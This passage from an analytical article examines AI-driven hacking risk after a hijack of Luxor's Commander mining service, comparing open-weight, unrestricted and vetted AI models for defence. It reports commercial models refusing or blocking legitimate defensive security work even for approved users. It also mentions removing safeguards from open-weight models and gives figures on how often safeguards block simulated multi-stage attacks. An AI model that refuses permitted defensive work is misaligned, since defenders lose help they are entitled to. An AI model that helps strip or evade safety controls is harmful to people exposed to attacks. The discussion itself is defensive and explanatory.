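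The two Astra models are also closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can download and abliterate them. The result is therefore indirect evidence for Hansen's forest, which consists of altered open-weight models. It is relevant because open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four to seven months. AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September 2026, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between late January and late April 2027.

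That date is only a rough guide. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps of spring 2026, and the Astra models have since made another large jump. If an open model catches up, the first of the three conditions would no longer offer reassurance, because the model's users can remove its safeguards permanently. The lack of defenders and the head start would still matter.

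The pace has been increasing. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The newer estimate implies nearly a sixfold increase in a year, up from nearly threefold.

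There is much less evidence for the other half of the premise, that attackers are multiplying. Cheap tools that need less skill should bring in more people, and the NCSC names six frameworks already in use, but nobody seems to have counted their users. Defenders are improving too. Horne says AI helps companies find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that Linux maintainers patched more than a thousand in one month. But his colleague Dave Chismon expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

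### What a steady 1.4% means

If better models are already producing more successful attacks, we should see it in the records of exploited flaws. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVEs). *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) also reported the milestone. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

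Yet the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This sounds reassuring, and for any single flaw it is, since a new one is no more likely than before to be dangerous. But the number of dangerous flaws is the share multiplied by the total:

exploited flaws = 1.4% × flaws published.

This gives about 670 for 2025. VulnCheck's catalogue already had 1,363 entries for 2026, with almost seven weeks of the year left. The rate has risen from about 1.8 a day to 4.3. Defenders who need to fix every exploited flaw in their own software therefore have, on average, more than twice as many to fix, and they have to pick them out of a much larger total number of flaws.

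The share of published flaws that are exploited is an unreliable measure. Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which alone increases the number of published flaws. This makes the constant share less reassuring, since it would have fallen if the number of published flaws had grown for this reason while exploitation stayed the same.

Many of the flaws are also very new. Zero Day Clock had counted 57,883 by the end of August, so around 40% of the year's total appeared in the following ten or eleven weeks. The median time from publication to exploitation is 80 days, so attackers may not have exploited many of these newer flaws yet. If VulnCheck's 1.4% refers to flaws published this year, it will probably rise as they exploit more of them.

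But some of the increase in exploited flaws may come from better detection, since a company that sets more decoys will catch more attackers even if the number of attackers hasn't changed. VulnCheck's decoys, for example, caught attackers using eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

The surge in published flaws mostly reflects the work of people who report flaws rather than exploit them. In July VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and one of its researchers said that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Many reports are also minor. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, says over 90% of the submissions he has received in recent years fell below "high" severity. In the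 podcast episode *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, Wilson (2026) likewise objects to counting fixes, because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others.

The fourth premise therefore holds, though less strongly than the laboratory results suggest. Exploited flaws have roughly doubled in a year, while the hacking tasks that models can complete were on course to become almost six times as long. The comparison is loose because the two figures measure different things, but attackers have clearly not turned all of that ability into attacks.

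These counts may all omit the Commander breach. Companies often fix flaws in their own cloud services without requesting a CVE number, and a stolen password never gets one. A business that relies on such services could therefore face a growing risk that hardly shows up in the public catalogues.

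## Is running unrestricted AI models the only defence?

Hansen said Luxor had put most feature work on hold, bought its own GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and used unrestricted open-weight models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. He urged similar services to do the same, calling it "your only defense".

That advice makes three claims: defenders need AI, the AI must not refuse their requests, and nothing else works. There is good evidence that defenders need AI, mixed evidence that refusals are a serious obstacle, and very little evidence that nothing else works.

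Luxor hasn't published when this work began or what it found. If it began before 14 November, it didn't prevent the hijack. The models may have missed the weakness, or found it too late for anyone to fix it. The attackers may also have used something a search of the code wouldn't reveal, such as a stolen password.

### Why it helps to search first

When a company fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it again, however good the attacker's model is. The company's engineers can also give their model the source code and a test copy of the system to break, while an outsider with the same model usually sees only what the service exposes to the internet. If the flaw is in cloud software, one repair can protect every customer at once.

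AI models have become good at this kind of search. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic sells such models, but maintainers of Bitcoin software describe a similar change. After the Coldcard thefts, volunteers called the Bitcoin Red Team used AI to scan 501 open-source projects. By 8 August they had 7,958 findings, about 16 per project, and had rated 1,280 of them high or critical, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. Not all of the findings will be real, but maintainers have confirmed many of the serious ones. Calle, a developer who helped lead the work, concluded that every project now needs its own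 permanent AI audit.

So a company like Luxor would be unwise to leave this kind of search to its attackers. But searching first doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a product has ten flaws an attacker could find, and the owner's search independently has an 85% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so about 80% of the time at least one flaw remains. That flaw may not be enough to let an attacker in, but the owner can't count on that.

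### When the model refuses

Commercial models often refuse security work because attackers and defenders use the same skills. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Ordinary code review is still possible, but the models may refuse when a defender wants to prove that a suspected flaw is real. This often means exploiting the flaw on a test copy, and a thief would make much the same request.

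Francis Pouliot, who founded the exchange Bull Bitcoin, said an open-weight Chinese model found a way to steal money from a project he was auditing, demonstrated it on a private test network and helped him patch it. The American models he pays for refused to review the patch. Rob Hamilton, who runs the Bitcoin insurer AnchorWatch, had passed identity checks for OpenAI's trusted-access program, but its safeguards still stopped him from analyzing code whose flaws he had responsibly disclosed. He later got access to a specialized OpenAI model, which blocked him within 19 minutes. He wrote that well-intentioned hackers will run into these problems but criminals will not.

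These are a few people's experiences, and Bitcoin Magazine gives no count of how often approved defenders run into refusals. But these cases show that approval may not be enough to prevent refusals.

Another advantage of owning the hardware is that nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded to its own GPUs. This became obvious in June 2026, when a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models and Anthropic took both offline to comply. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts objected, many of whom regularly used open models for audits. The code the model examines and the list of flaws it finds can also stay on the premises.

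The main drawback of open-weight models is that they are less capable. AISI found that the best ones trailed closed models by four to seven months, and many crypto companies regard them as second best. On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, published an open letter from more than 70 organizations, including mining firms. They asked AI companies for computing power, secure places to review code, direct contact with the companies' security teams and early access to models with strong security skills. They complained that restrictions forced defenders to use less capable open-weight models. The letter suggests that they did not see those models as the only defence.

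### Vetted access, and whether Luxor could get it

Alternatively, an AI company can check who its customers are and relax the safeguards for those it approves. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Early partners included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, according to Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to let these organizations find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. In June, the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026) reported. Glasswing was for critical software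 and infrastructure, so a maker of mining software was not an obvious candidate.

Since 6 October, Anthropic has had a single program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules, and the last column here shows how they apply to Luxor.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Could Luxor qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days | Probably |
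| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer | Possibly |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | None | Unlikely |

None of the tiers has a minimum company size. For Defense Access, Luxor would have to verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. The authentication and key rules get stricter on 15 December. Commander is Luxor's own product, so testing it would count as internal use. Companies needed no special status under the earlier, single-tier version either. On 2 September, Anthropic emailed somebody at Fintable to say it had unblocked basic penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in (*You have been approved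 into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

Red Team Access has stricter requirements. An in-house team needs proof of an established security program, such as a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also needs evidence of its testers' skill, and someone with authority over the systems has to approve every test in advance. Outsiders can't see the paperwork that would show whether Luxor could meet these conditions.

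The difference between the two tiers matters for what Hansen wants to do. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd gives Anthropic's results from a test of multi-stage attacks. The safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A company that wants to confirm suspected flaws probably needs only Defense Access, but one that wants to rehearse a whole intrusion needs Red Team Access.

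A company that only wants to check its own code has a simpler option. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. Luxor therefore had alternatives to an unrestricted model for months before the hijack, though it isn't publicly known whether it tried any.

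Hansen could fairly point to drawbacks in vetted access. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals, normally requires them to let it retain their data, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) also describes a wider worry that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security team might sensibly use a vetted model for most of its work and keep an open-weight one in case the vetted model refuses a request or becomes unavailable. But these drawbacks do not make an unrestricted model the only defence.

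### The backlog of fixes

Models can search for flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers in the 2 November version. The ledger had 37,966 findings in total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) notes that the ledger had grown by 11,813 findings since early September, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15.

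Those figures make the backlog look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. The 217 are the part of that total with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, so about 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but maintainers can't be blamed for leaving flaws unfixed when nobody has told them about them. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws, so neither is a disinterested referee.)

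Even 12% leaves a long queue, and possible flaws have to wait for review before they join it. By early October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but reviewed only about 6,000, because it didn't have enough people to check them. Sending out unchecked reports leaves the checking to maintainers. Of 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanner, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

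The Glasswing partners may have done better with their own software, but it is hard to tell. Todd reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of them disclosed how many flaws they had patched. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough.

Repairs seem to go faster when the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though the article doesn't show how serious they were or how many remain. It also helps to check findings carefully before reporting them, as KIberblick does. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports, although a batch that small is much easier to handle.

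Luxor controls Commander's code, so it can fix flaws without waiting for a volunteer maintainer to respond. This makes the pause in feature work the best part of Hansen's plan. With GPUs, a company can find more weaknesses, but somebody has to work out which ones matter and repair them without breaking anything, and the engineers who can do that are usually the ones building new features. A company that bought the GPUs but kept its engineers on other work would mostly get a longer list of unfixed weaknesses, which would help any intruder who found it.

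### A good guy with a gun

Hansen's argument resembles an American slogan against gun control, that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. The resemblance is closest on supply, because attackers and defenders can download the same open-weight models and nobody can recall the copies. Thieves would still have access to Kimi K3 if Luxor declined to use it, so Luxor has a good reason to use the models that already exist.

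It is a weaker argument for releasing more powerful open models, because each release helps attackers as well as defenders. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI backed an industry letter arguing that open-weight models can "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories also argue that open models expand access and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. These are real benefits, and the Bitcoin Red Team is a good example. But the signatories have commercial interests in open models (Nvidia sells the GPUs), and wide access also lets criminals keep models that no company can monitor or shut off.

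Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly each can act on what the model finds. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works. Luxor, by its own account, patched Commander within two hours of detecting the changes, so a company that runs its own cloud service can sometimes keep up. A volunteer project may take months to release a patch, and its users then have to install it. Power and water systems can be even harder to protect. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of them as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

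The slogan also misdescribes what Luxor is doing. A gun is for use against an attacker who has already arrived, whereas Luxor is searching for flaws before an attacker can use them. Once the Commander hijackers had begun to change settings, a model that looks for flaws in code would not have helped send the machines back to the right pool. Luxor and its customers needed other controls for that.

### Controls on where the work goes

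Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Todd that fast AI discovery "must be paired with architectural defenses". For a mining fleet, this means designing the system to limit what an intruder can do once inside. The owner can restrict changes to the pool or account without knowing how the intruder got in.

Luxor hasn't disclosed the flaw, so the table covers two possibilities. The attackers may have had one person's login, or they may have been able to send any command from Commander's cloud.

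| Control | With one stolen login | With full control of Commander's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Stops the change if that login can't edit pools | Doesn't help |
| Second approval for bulk changes | Stops the change | Helps only if the approval happens outside Commander |
| List of allowed pools on each machine | Stops the change | Stops the change if Commander can't edit the list |
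| Alert when credited hashrate drops | Shortens the hijack | Shortens the hijack |
| Fast rollback | Shortens the hijack | Shortens the hijack if it works without Commander |

Narrow permissions are the cheapest alternative. Staff who monitor temperatures or reboot machines don't need the right to change pools, and neither does a program that only adjusts power. Under Anthropic's rules for vetted access, large customers likewise grant access by role, and keys have to expire quickly so that a stolen one soon stops working. But if the flaw in Commander let attackers skip the permission checks, narrow permissions would have made no difference.

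**A second approval** costs little because most owners don't need to change pools in a hurry. If a site with 1 EH/s waits six hours to move to a pool that pays 1% more, it loses about $48 at the December hashprice, while an hour of hijacking costs it about $790. The site could also limit how many machines may change pools at once. If only 5% of the diverted machines could have moved each hour, a hijack lasting 2.6 hours would have cost Luxor's customers about $3,900 instead of $42,000. Both the approval and the limit have to be enforced outside Commander.

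**A list on the machine** would be the strongest of the five. The firmware would reject any destination that the owner hadn't approved with a key kept outside Commander. The list has to include the account as well as the pool. Otherwise, it would not have protected a customer who already mined at OCEAN from attackers using a different OCEAN account. It also has to remain in place through firmware updates, since Commander can install those. A firewall at the site is a rough substitute, but it generally checks only the pool's address.

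**Alerts** can be fast because large sites send so many shares. If each machine sends one every ten seconds, a site with 4,900 machines sends about 29,400 a minute. Random variation in that count is only about 0.6%, so a 5% drop is clear within a minute. Delays come from the pool's use of longer averages in its reports. Ten minutes into a complete diversion, an hourly average has fallen by only 17%, which could be mistaken for a few machines overheating. An alert that compares credited with reported hashrate should therefore use averages over short periods.

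**Fast rollback** needs a saved copy of the approved settings and a way to apply it over the site's local network, in case Luxor has taken Commander offline. Restoring the settings before shutting out the intruder may achieve nothing, because the intruder can change them again. But the loss depends mostly on how long the changed settings stay in place. At the reported 13 EH/s, detecting the change and restoring every machine within half an hour would have cut the loss to about $8,000.

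An independent alert and a rehearsed rollback could have limited the Commander hijack, and a protected list on each machine could have prevented the redirection, however the attackers got in. None of these measures requires an AI model. But an intruder who can't redirect the machines may still be able to switch them off or read customers' data. Finding and fixing flaws helps against those risks too, and an AI search is worth paying for if the company has the staff to act on the results.
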